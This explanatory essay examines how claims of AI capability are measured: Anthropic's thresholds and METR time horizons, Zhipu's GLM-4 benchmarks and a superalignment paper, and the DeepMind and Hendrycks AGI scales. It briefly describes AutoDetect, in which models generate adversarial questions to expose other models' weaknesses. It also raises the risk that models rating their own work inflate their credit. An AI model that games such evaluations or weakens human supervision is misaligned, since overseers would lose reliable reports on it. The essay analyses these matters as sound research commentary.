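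Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), an announcement for customers published the same day as the system card, describes a tester who used the model to migrate 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, work that would have taken an engineering team weeks. This is compatible with the system card, because a code migration is a well-defined job that tests can check, while a senior researcher also has to decide which jobs are worth doing. But someone who read only the announcement would probably think the model was closer to replacing engineers than someone who read only the system card would.

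METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, checked this part of the assessment. It examined whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development (METR, 2026). METR had access for ten business days and gave the model five tasks, including a limited-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible and a task that tested conceptual arguments.

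Anthropic reports that the external results were consistent with its own conclusion. This is useful support, but much weaker than an audit. METR worked under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR states that it did not try to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold. For the earlier Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

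The newest model on the Transparency Hub is Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026. Anthropic treats it as crossing CB-1 but neither of the higher thresholds, and tested its biological abilities only with automated tests, not with human experts. It reasoned that stronger models had stayed below the higher thresholds, so Haiku must be below them too. This saves a lot of work, but any mistake in judging the stronger models carries over to Haiku. It also assumes that abilities rise and fall together, which is not quite true. On one part of a test about predicting the properties of RNA, Haiku scored higher than the much larger Mythos 5.1, although it struggled to use its predictions to design anything.

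### How METR measures a time horizon

Anthropic also cites METR's time horizon, the length of tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed it because benchmark scores gave little idea of what a model could do in practice. People who haven't seen a benchmark's questions can't tell much from a score of 60%, but most have some idea of what an hour's work is.

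The procedure has four steps.

1. METR collects software tasks of very different lengths, now more than a hundred, and times people with the relevant expertise on them.
2. It runs the model on every task, about eight times each by the account in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and records how often the model succeeds.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. Using the logarithm means that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from four hours to eight.
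4. It reads off the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, or through 80% for a stricter standard.

The curve is of the same family as the formulas for human ratings and chess scores. For a task that takes people a time *t*, it can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

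Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Fitting the curve to those two figures gives a *b* of about 0.4, so each doubling in task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The model would complete about 71% of one-hour tasks and 30% of twenty-hour ones. Its 95% horizon would be roughly two minutes, though a curve with only two parameters is unreliable that far from its midpoint.

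The claim that "Claude can do five-hour tasks" is therefore incomplete without the success rate, and the 27-minute figure is more relevant to anyone who has to use the first answer unchecked.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon by how long a human expert would need for a task, not how long the model spends working. The two are easy to confuse, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the horizon as working time when it states that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for 'at least' 16 hours". A model might finish a task that would take an expert 16 hours in twenty minutes, or run for days and fail.

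### From one hour to at least sixteen

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks and new testing software, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The 50% horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 estimate was about half an hour longer than the earlier one, although the model had not changed. METR considers most such differences to be within the large uncertainty of its original estimates. The original upper limit for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from having too little data.

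METR evaluated Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated that its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was at least 16 hours. This is a lower bound because METR had too few sufficiently long tasks. METR needs enough tasks that a model fails to estimate its horizon, and stronger models fail fewer of them. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a later model with a reported horizon of 20 hours would not necessarily be better than Mythos Preview.

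METR also corrected its statistical method in March 2026. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so figures from before and after it are not directly comparable. A 20% error could easily account for the whole gap between two models released a few months apart, but it is far too small to explain the sixteenfold rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview.

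The rise is impressive, and the time horizon is more informative than "near-human" because it specifies the kind of task, the comparison group and the success rate. But it covers only software tasks, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that Claude could do two days of a nurse's or a negotiator's work, or even two days of a programmer's if much of that time goes into finding out what a client wants.

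### Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure of its progress toward automated research. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic uses "leads" for work that it rates AL4 on its own automation scale, and people still supervise that work. It also disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings.

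Using models as raters makes it practical to classify a large amount of work, but errors in Claude's judgment can then affect the measurement of Claude's contribution. If a newer model describes its own part in a project more confidently, or a newer rater gives Claude more credit, the share could rise even if Claude did no more of the work. It would help to have people outside the company rate a sample independently. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be explained by generous rating alone, but the exact figure is less reliable than the upward trend.

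The 26% figure is also consistent with Anthropic's finding that Claude has not doubled the pace of its research. Suppose Claude's 26% of the work had taken 26% of the total time and now took no time, while the rest took as long as before. The whole would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). On these assumptions, Claude would have to do half of the work to double the pace. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

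### The developer sets the thresholds and judges them

Unlike the label "near-human", a capability threshold can guide decisions. Calling Claude 3 near-human didn't require Anthropic to do anything differently, but treating a model as having crossed CB-1 commits the company to filters, access controls and protection against theft of the model. Outsiders can check whether those safeguards exist and argue about whether they are sufficient.

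Anthropic doesn't base its safeguards on the thresholds alone. Opus 5.5 is below CB-2, but the company still restricts its use for biology research that could serve harmful purposes as well as good ones. Anthropic places Haiku 5.5 on the same side of both biological thresholds as Opus, but gives it narrower safeguards because it judges Haiku to be much less capable. This is sensible, and it means the safeguards still depend a good deal on the company's judgment of how near a model is to a threshold.

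Capability thresholds also reverse the commercial incentive. In 2024 Anthropic stood to gain from calling its product near-human. A company that has tied expensive safeguards to a threshold has a reason to conclude that its model hasn't reached it. That is a reason to want someone else to make the judgment, or at least to want the test set beforehand. It doesn't show that Anthropic's conclusions are wrong, and its treatment of CB-1 goes against the incentive.

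Anthropic can also revise a threshold. An earlier version of CB-2 applied to models that could significantly help people trying to develop new weapons. Version 3.3 of the policy instead requires that the model substitute for scarce world-leading expertise. The new threshold is strictly harder to cross, because a model could help a weapons team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the newsletter writer thezvi objected to the change and complained that the company called it a "clarification" in the system card, though the policy itself describes it as a revision.

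There is a case for the new wording. "Significantly help" is vague, and if rare expertise is the main obstacle to a new weapon, it makes sense to measure whether a model removes that obstacle. thezvi answers that many obstacles together provide protection, and that lowering several obstacles other than expertise could be dangerous too. He seems right about this, since the evidence from the crop-disease exercise is about that kind of partial help.

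On AI research, thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* argues that models had reached the top of the available autonomy tests, which left Anthropic relying on informal impressions. This complaint has less force against the assessment of Opus 5.5, whose score of 55.8% leaves plenty of room for improvement. But Anthropic wrote that test, chose the 85% mark, and would be the first to know if a model passed it.

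## GLM-4: parity with GPT-4 and the claim of superhuman intelligence

The Chinese company Zhipu AI released the language model GLM-4 in January 2024. Zhipu began in 2019 as a spinoff of Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to The Standard's *Chinas Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030*. Its founder, Jie Tang, is a professor at Tsinghua, and Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies* reports that he started the company with state backing. At the launch, Zhipu claimed near parity with GPT-4 overall, according to the news site Maginative. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, was slightly more cautious, saying that GLM-4 was approaching GPT-4's level on language benchmarks.

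Later that year, Tang co-wrote a paper that opened with the claim that superhuman intelligence had already arrived. GLM-4's claimed parity with GPT-4 is a comparison between two models, so it can't support that claim without evidence about people.

### What Zhipu compared GLM-4 with

Zhipu's team began training an earlier model in late 2021 to match or surpass OpenAI's GPT-3, according to *ChatGLM*, the technical report on the GLM series (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024). The team trained GLM-4 on about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly in Chinese and English, and then refined it with example answers and human ratings.

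Zeng and colleagues compare GLM-4 with other models on more than a dozen benchmarks, including MMLU, AlignBench and LongBench-Chat. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from exams in mathematics, history, computer science and other subjects. AlignBench has 683 requests in Chinese, in eight categories that range from mathematics to role play. LongBench-Chat tests how well a model handles long texts, with tasks such as answering questions about them. The report gives results for the GLM-4 of January 2024 and for an improved version from May.

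| Test | GLM-4, January 2024 | GLM-4, May 2024 | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (% correct) | 81.5 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 86.7 | 86.8 |
| AlignBench | 7.66 | 8.00 | 7.46 | 8.00 | 7.53 |
| LongBench-Chat, English | not given | 87.3 | not given | 85.0 | 87.7 |
| LongBench-Chat, Chinese | not given | 84.0 | not given | 82.1 | 82.7 |

On MMLU, the May version of GLM-4 reached about 96% of GPT-4's score, but it made nearly a quarter more mistakes, getting 16.7% of the questions wrong compared with GPT-4's 13.6%.

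The May version beat the original GPT-4 on five other academic benchmarks, which covered school mathematics, competition mathematics, reasoning, graduate-level science and writing short programs. The January version, the one Zhipu had launched, beat it on only one of the five and tied on another. The May version was still behind the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024 on all five and on MMLU. So Zhipu had roughly caught up with the GPT-4 of 2023, but not with OpenAI's newer version.

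How GLM-4 compares with GPT-4 also depends on the benchmark. GLM-4 scored higher on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems (78.5 to 67.0), but lower on NaturalCodeBench, which uses programming requests from real users (47.1 to 52.8). Zeng and colleagues trust HumanEval less because its problems have turned up in models' training data.

AlignBench has a different weakness, which is that GPT-4 marks the answers. It scores each one on several dimensions against a reference answer. If GPT-4 favours answers that resemble its own, this would have hurt GLM-4. But GPT-4 may overlook mistakes that it would have made itself, and its marks don't show how a Chinese teacher or lawyer would have answered the same request. LongBench-Chat also uses GPT-4 as the judge. The GLM team developed both benchmarks, which could have helped GLM-4 even without cheating, since developers tend to work on the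 skills they have decided to measure.

Zeng and colleagues also write that GLM-4 outperformed GPT-4 Turbo on AlignBench, but their own table has the two tied at 8.00. (The overall scores fit a formula that gives mathematics and logic half of the weight. If all eight categories counted equally, GLM-4 would be ahead by 0.04.)

None of the ten tables of results in the GLM-4 report includes a human score. Zeng and colleagues conclude that GLM-4 matches the leading models and in some cases outperforms them, a claim they can test without comparing GLM-4 to people.

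### How one model inherits another's label

A reader who has heard GPT-4 described as human-level could still reach a conclusion about GLM-4 in three steps:

1. GPT-4 performs at human level.
2. GLM-4 performs about as well as GPT-4.
3. Therefore GLM-4 performs at human level.

This reasoning works for height because height is a single number that people measure the same way each time. If Anna is as tall as Ben and Ben is as tall as Carl, then Anna is as tall as Carl. The same reasoning may not hold for "human-level", which isn't a single number and isn't measured the same way each time.

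The first step is true only for particular tasks and people. GPT-4 did about as well as newly qualified lawyers on the bar exam as a whole, but much worse than they did on the written half. Wang and colleagues, whose test gave GPT-4 a cognitive age of 20, called its planning "barely satisfactory". The human scores may also be unreliable, because the people in such comparisons are sometimes few, badly paid or poorly matched to the task.

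The second step relies on other tasks. GLM-4's published results don't include the bar exam, and the AlignBench results don't show how GPT-4 compares with people on those 683 requests. GLM-4 could therefore equal GPT-4 on every benchmark in Zhipu's report and still fail the bar exam. The conclusion would follow only if GLM-4 matched GPT-4 on the tests where GPT-4 had matched people.

Even on a single test, two models can get nearly the same total with different strengths. AgentBench measures how well models carry out practical tasks, such as working in a computer's operating system or shopping online. GLM-4 scored 3.79 overall and the GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023 scored 3.77. GLM-4 did better on web shopping (68.3 to 52.8) but worse on operating-system tasks (36.8 to 40.3). If GPT-4 Turbo only just matched people on operating-system tasks, GLM-4 would fall short of them despite its slightly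 higher total.

Small gaps also add up when each model is compared only with the one before it. The GLM-4 of January 2024 was 4.9 points behind GPT-4 on MMLU. If reviewers treated any gap below five points as parity, a third model scoring 77 would match GLM-4, and a fourth scoring 72.5 would match the third. The fourth model would then count as "human-level" with a score almost 14 points below GPT-4's, even though nobody had tested a person since the first comparison.

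The obvious way to compare a new model with people is to give the model and a suitable group of people the same test, without using GPT-4's score. That can be expensive, since qualified lawyers and biologists have to be paid. GPT-4 can reasonably stand in for people if it has already matched them on that test and the new model matches GPT-4 on each part of it, though the result still applies only to that test.

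### Tang's keynote on the road to AGI

In 2024, Tang gave an invited talk, *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In the abstract, he said he would cover the history of AI from China's perspective, the risks and opportunities of AGI, and how his team had built its models (Tang, 2024).

Tang's slides for *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI* used GPT-4 as the yardstick even more openly than the technical report did. One slide divides GLM-4's score by GPT-4's on six tests of using tools, with results from 97.8% on competition mathematics to 116.4% on web search, where GLM-4 was right 78.1% of the time and GPT-4 67.1%. A figure above 100% means only that GLM-4 beat GPT-4, and a competent librarian might have beaten both at web search.

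Near the end of the talk, Tang turned to GLM-4's successors. One slide, labeled "AGI?", shows a path from a text-only chatbot to assistants that can see and operate a computer, and then to assistants in robots. The next slide includes the phrases "AGI vs. ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and "SuperIntelligence and SuperAlignment". The slides don't define these terms, but they place them under the heading "GLM-4.5 and Beyond", so in this talk superintelligence was a topic for future work, not a description of GLM-4.

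### "We have witnessed superhuman intelligence"

By December the language had changed. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) open *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* with "We have witnessed superhuman intelligence", which they credit to the fast development of language models. Minlie Huang, the first author, and Tang, the last of the five, are both at Tsinghua and had both worked on the GLM-4 report.

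Tang's company, Zhipu, sells models of the kind the paper calls superhuman, but the paper gives only his university affiliation. The paper doesn't mention GLM-4, so it doesn't directly advertise Zhipu's product.

The meaning of "superhuman intelligence" changes over the first two pages. The abstract uses the phrase without any limits. The introduction supports it by pointing to "human-level or even beyond-human-level performance on many benchmarks", but the sentence names no benchmark, score or comparison group. A little later, the paper says superhuman intelligence has been witnessed "in many tasks", a much more modest claim. The paper then discusses the "potential development" of superhuman intelligence and defines it as AI that would "exceed human intelligence in nearly all domains" and keep improving itself. The part about domains comes from OpenAI's 2023 announcement of its superalignment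 project.

These claims need very different evidence. A calculator is superhuman at a task, and by 2024 several language models probably were too. Exceeding people in nearly all domains is close to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, although he also requires a wide margin. Many high benchmark scores could support the first claim without settling the second. Read charitably, Huang and colleagues thought models were already superhuman at many tasks and might later become superintelligent. That view is defensible, but someone who reads only the abstract would probably take them to mean that models were already superintelligent.

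The paper contains some evidence against that stronger reading. It describes AutoDetect, a system in which language models write questions designed to expose another model's weaknesses. AutoDetect reportedly succeeded more than 30% of the time against top models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Those questions were meant to be hard, so the figure isn't a failure rate for ordinary requests. Even a superhuman system can have weaknesses, but if automated questioning finds them this easily, it is hard to believe that the models of 2024 exceeded people in nearly every domain.

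### Superalignment as learning from noisy labels

Most of the paper is about the technical problem of superalignment. Huang and colleagues define this as designing methods that learn efficiently and at scale from noisy labels, when the task is too complex for experts to label reliably and the model is stronger than the experts. In training from human feedback, a label is a rater's judgment, such as a score for one answer or a choice between two, and a noisy label is one that may be wrong.

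They argue that the usual training methods quietly assume good labels. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts the model so as to maximize roughly this quantity:

average reward − β × (distance from the model before this stage)

The second term keeps the model from changing too much, and β sets how strongly. Because the reward model is trained on raters' choices, the method treats their mistakes as correct judgments of quality.

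A simple calculation shows when this matters. Suppose that a careful rater would prefer answer A to answer B with probability *p*, but that actual raters reverse this judgment a fraction ε of the time. The probability that the label favours A is then:

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If *p* is 0.9 and ε is 0.2, p′ is 0.74. The gap between the two answers' reward scores, calculated with the formula that links raters' choices to those scores, shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.0, but A still scores higher. If ε is 0.5, p′ is also 0.5 and the labels carry no information. Above 0.5, training pushes the model towards the worse answer.

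Collecting more labels therefore helps against random mistakes as long as ε stays below one half. It doesn't help if raters repeatedly make the same mistake on one kind of question, because ε can be above one half for those questions even if raters are right most of the time overall.

Huang and colleagues propose a cycle with three models to reduce the need for human labels. An *attacker* writes requests likely to expose weaknesses, a *learner* answers them, and a *critic* explains what is wrong with the answers so that the learner can improve. People check only a small proportion of cases. Huang and colleagues call this a conceptual framework that would be very difficult to run smoothly in general, though feasible for some mathematics and programming tasks. They also cite research in which models trained repeatedly on their own output became less varied or began to forget rare events.

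Noisy labels are a problem even if superhuman intelligence hasn't arrived. A tired lawyer who checks a hundred-page contract will produce some wrong labels even if the model that wrote it is a much worse lawyer than she is. The paper's definition requires both a hard task and a model stronger than the experts, but a hard task is enough to make labels unreliable. Some of the remedies also work with ordinary models. Huang and colleagues cite OpenAI's experiments in which critic models helped people find more of the mistakes in summaries and programs.

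The larger claim matters for how much human supervision to give up. If models were better than people in nearly all domains, human labels would be worse than AI labels almost everywhere, and replacing most of them with an AI critic would lose little. But if models are superhuman at some tasks and weak at others, people are still the better judges of many answers, and a system that gives them a "minimal role" throws away good labels. It could also hide mistakes, because Huang and colleagues allow all three models to be versions of the same one, and a critic won't catch mistakes that come from blind spots it shares with the learner. The paper would be stronger if it listed the tasks the models had already mastered, since those are the tasks where human labels most need replacing.

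### Another Tsinghua paper says no model has surpassed people

In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) work on much the same problem from the opposite assumption, that "no current model has yet surpassed human intelligence". They conclude that existing alignment methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, remain effective. They treat superhuman AI as a future case and simulate it, using weak models in place of people and a stronger model in place of the future system. Three of the five authors are in Tsinghua's electronic engineering department.

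They use several weak models at once, because people disagree and one supervisor can't represent them all. Suppose three weak models label an answer to a science question, two as correct and one as incorrect. The strong model could learn from the average of the three labels. In the Bayesian version, it instead predicts a positive number for each option, such as 8 for "correct" and 2 for "incorrect". Dividing 8 by the total of 10 gives a probability of 0.8. Predicting 80 and 20 would give the same probability with more certainty, so the strong model can also record how much evidence there is for its estimate.

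Cui and colleagues also trained the model with a version of the calculation above that includes a small constant for the chance that a label is reversed. So they developed methods for noisy labels without claiming that anything superhuman existed.

The two papers contradict each other less than their introductions suggest. Cui and colleagues seem to mean surpassing human intelligence "in all aspects", the phrase they use for the future case. Huang and colleagues, in their more careful sentence, refer to many tasks. Both claims could be true of the same model with the same scores. The papers do disagree about whether methods that depend on human feedback still work. A list of the tasks on which those methods now fail would do more to settle that than arguing about the word "superhuman".

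Other papers on the subject distinguish current models' abilities from superhuman intelligence. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which introduced the kind of simulation Cui and colleagues use, treats superhuman models as something researchers might develop this decade. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) credits language models with superhuman performance on several benchmarks but states that superintelligent systems "do not exist yet".

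### The GLM models in late 2026

Zhipu's leaders have since used very different standards for superhuman intelligence. In September 2025, Business Day (2025) reported that Zhang considered superintelligence too vague a concept for a specific timeline. He thought that reaching or exceeding human intelligence by 2030 might mean surpassing people in one or several respects while "still falling far short in many areas". Such a system would be superhuman at some tasks but wouldn't be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

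In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhang also said that AGI has no authoritative definition. He said one common view is that AI counts as AGI once it reaches the average human level across a range of abilities.

Tang set a far more demanding test in a letter to staff in mid-2026. According to etnet's *智譜創始人唐傑︰未來兩年戰略性投入四大核心引擎，直指AGI下一個技術高地*, he defines AGI by the ability to create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. Hardly any human has done that, so the test compares AI with Einstein rather than the average person. Tang described AI as still on its way to this point and called the move from there to superintelligence irreversible. This is hard to square with the 2024 paper, because AGI should not still have been ahead if superhuman intelligence in the broad sense had already arrived. The letter also set out a two-year plan to work on long tasks,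 societies of cooperating AI agents, models that train themselves and safety, rather than pursue quick income from applications.

The models have improved a great deal. GLM-5, which Zhipu released in February 2026, has 744 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network (Caixin Global, 2026). In June, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark. In August, Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.ai abroad, released an update for coding, long tasks and cybersecurity (TechNode, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark*, 2026). Like the 2024 results, these results compare the models with other models or with earlier versions.

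The newest model is GLM-5.4, which became available to subscribers on 23 November 2026 and added the ability to interpret images, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026) reports that the model runs 28 of its layers twice. This adds processing steps without adding parameters. Zhipu claims that the model, with about 750 billion parameters, is as intelligent as models with two to three trillion.

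That comparison is even harder to interpret than parity with GPT-4, because models of the same size can differ greatly in ability. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* points out that Zhipu published no benchmark results with the launch. The company has also yet to release the model's parameters for others to download and test. It admits that GLM-5.4 tends to reason for too long. In an early independent test cited by Xataka, the model took 431 minutes, compared with 109 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and used about 15 times as many tokens.

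## Two scales that replace the labels with scores

"Human-level" would be easier to check if everyone used the same tasks, comparison group and pass mark. Two groups of researchers have tried to settle those choices in advance by proposing scales for AGI. Google DeepMind's 2023 scale sorts systems into levels by the share of people they outperform. The other, from an October 2025 paper whose first author is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, gives each system a percentage score.

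### The "Levels of AGI" grid

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI in *Position: Levels of AGI* and objected that some rewarded breadth regardless of how well a system performs. Their grid therefore rates performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of non-physical tasks it can do, including learning new skills.

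| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | not rated | calculator software | online crowdwork by people |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
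| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of people | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" until a revision in 2025. "Skilled adults" are people who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would compare a model only with people who are literate and fluent in English. To reach a level as a general system, a model has to perform that well on *most* tasks, and it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues thought the chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

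"Levels of AGI" put the chatbots of 2023 at Level 1, which it called "Emerging AGI". The name is unfortunate because it sounds like a claim that AGI has arrived, when the level requires little more than the performance of an unskilled person. The paper places most earlier definitions of AGI at Level 2 and the one in OpenAI's charter closer to Level 4. Two other researchers, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, had argued that these chatbots already were AGI, and the paper places their argument at Level 1. People who disagree about whether AGI exists may therefore agree about what the models can do but mean different levels by "AGI".

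AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, because it does this better than the world's top scientists, but it can't do much else. Morris and colleagues regard both performance and breadth as essential to AGI, so they reserve "artificial superintelligence" for a Level 5 system that is also general. A pocket calculator falls below the lowest AI level despite its speed at multiplication.

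Autonomy has its own six-step scale, which runs from people doing everything themselves, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. More capable models make the higher steps possible, but developers and users can choose a lower one. A system that answers only when someone asks it a question can still be an Expert AGI, but it might not count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires AGI to be "highly autonomous".

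Morris and colleagues did not write a test to go with the grid. They left open which tasks to include and hesitated to set a pass mark, even at 90% of the tasks. They expected the right mark to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people also perform unevenly across tasks. They describe their own placements on the grid as approximate.

### The ten domains of "A Definition of AGI"

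Hendrycks, Song and colleagues did choose the tasks in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). The 33 authors include Gary Marcus, who had criticized Microsoft's "Sparks" paper, and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in intelligence testing. The paper defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult.

Their list of tasks comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built it by giving people many tests and using statistics to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group points to a broad ability, such as reasoning or memory, made up of narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score.

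| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | predicting what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | finding the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solving a problem in geometry | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | planning a trip under several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | adding to a short list, then reversing it | 2 | 4 |
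| Long-term memory storage | recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | listing uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | saying which flat pattern can't be folded into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | transcribing a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copying a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Of those points, 12 came from handling images and sound (four for vision, six for hearing and two within working memory), and another 17 came from reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning. Neither model scored any points for storing new memories or for avoiding invented facts, which is worth four points within memory retrieval.

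GPT-4 could deserve both its zero for reasoning and its near-perfect score for deduction on CogLM, the test of cognitive age, because "deduction" covers tasks of very different difficulty. Readers can therefore learn little from a domain's name about what a model had to do to earn the points. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a tangled puzzle about who knows whom, who has a master's degree and who comes from Shanghai.

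People grade the tasks by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues think this makes the scale more durable than a fixed benchmark, which developers can train for, but they accept that different graders could arrive at different totals. The gap between two models' scores may therefore partly reflect who graded them, and the published totals come with no margin of error.

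In August 2026, the project's page still listed only these two scores, so 57% describes a model from 2025 and not the current frontier. Hendrycks and colleagues had thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year of publication.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) covers newer models, including two from Google's Gemini 3 series, but it uses a different set of eight abilities. The models were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding. Their weakest areas included planning and object permanence, the knowledge that hidden objects still exist. GPT-4 had scored 96 on object permanence in CogLM. Converting the 2026 results into a score out of 100 on the Hendrycks scale would be a mistake.

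### One system, several verdicts

People who agree on every domain score can still disagree about whether a system is human-level, because they may combine the scores differently. The two systems below are invented. A score of 100 stands for a well-educated adult, and scores can go higher.

| Domain | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 160 | 95 |
| Reading and writing | 130 | 95 |
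| Mathematics | 180 | 95 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 110 | 95 |
| Working memory | 90 | 95 |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | 95 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 70 | 95 |
| Vision | 80 | 95 |
| Hearing | 105 | 95 |
| Speed | 115 | 95 |
| **Mean** | **105** | **95** |
| **Minimum** | **10** | **95** |
| **Domains above 100** | **6** | **0** |
| **Mean with scores capped at 100** | **85** | **95** |

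System A's scores add up to 1,050, so its mean is 105 and it counts as human-level if the mean has to reach the human mark of 100. It also passes if it has to beat that mark in most domains, since it does so in six of the ten. If *every* domain has to reach 100, it fails because its memory score is far below that. System B fails all three tests, though it comes within five points of the human mark in every domain.

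Hendrycks and colleagues use a rule similar to the one in the last row, because no domain can earn more than its ten points. Under that rule, A's brilliance at mathematics can't make up for its poor memory, and B overtakes it. Under Levels of AGI, whether A passes depends on what "most tasks" means. A passes if just over half is enough, but not if a system needs nine domains out of ten.

The right rule depends on the purpose. A mathematician who can keep track of the project for both herself and the model would prefer A, while a company that wants to hand over an ordinary office job would do better with B. Real models look more like A, which is why Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, accepts that people could call Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI but finds the label confusing. The label reflects how much more general the model is than earlier AI, but doesn't show the tasks at which it is worse than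 people.

### Who counts as skilled, and what counts as intelligence

A model's rating on the Levels of AGI depends heavily on who counts as a skilled adult. On the bar exam, GPT-4 beat more than half of first-time candidates but fewer than half of those who passed. It was therefore Competent if the skilled adults are law graduates, but not if they are newly qualified lawyers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing definitions of AGI, similarly argues that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail. It adds that certification, future revisions and the choice of benchmarks are still tied to Google DeepMind, which also builds models that the grid would rate.

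The grid also has only two columns, so a system that can do ten kinds of task and one that can do ten thousand may both count as "general". According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized this split and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many tasks an AI agent masters and how varied they are. In their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they otherwise credit the grid with allowing a more nuanced discussion than a single label does.

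Hendrycks and colleagues stated more of these choices explicitly, which makes them easier to dispute. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares their scale with McGrew's list of 16 broad human abilities and notes that they excluded six physical or sensory ones. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors. That is a reasonable argument for excluding smell and touch, but it makes it strange to give a fifth of the total to vision and hearing. A well-educated deaf adult would lose most of the points for hearing and some of those for working memory, yet nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence.

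They do say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, a stricter standard than having a college degree. Many of the well-educated people the definition mentions would fall short of it, so a model that scores 90% could already be more versatile than some of them.

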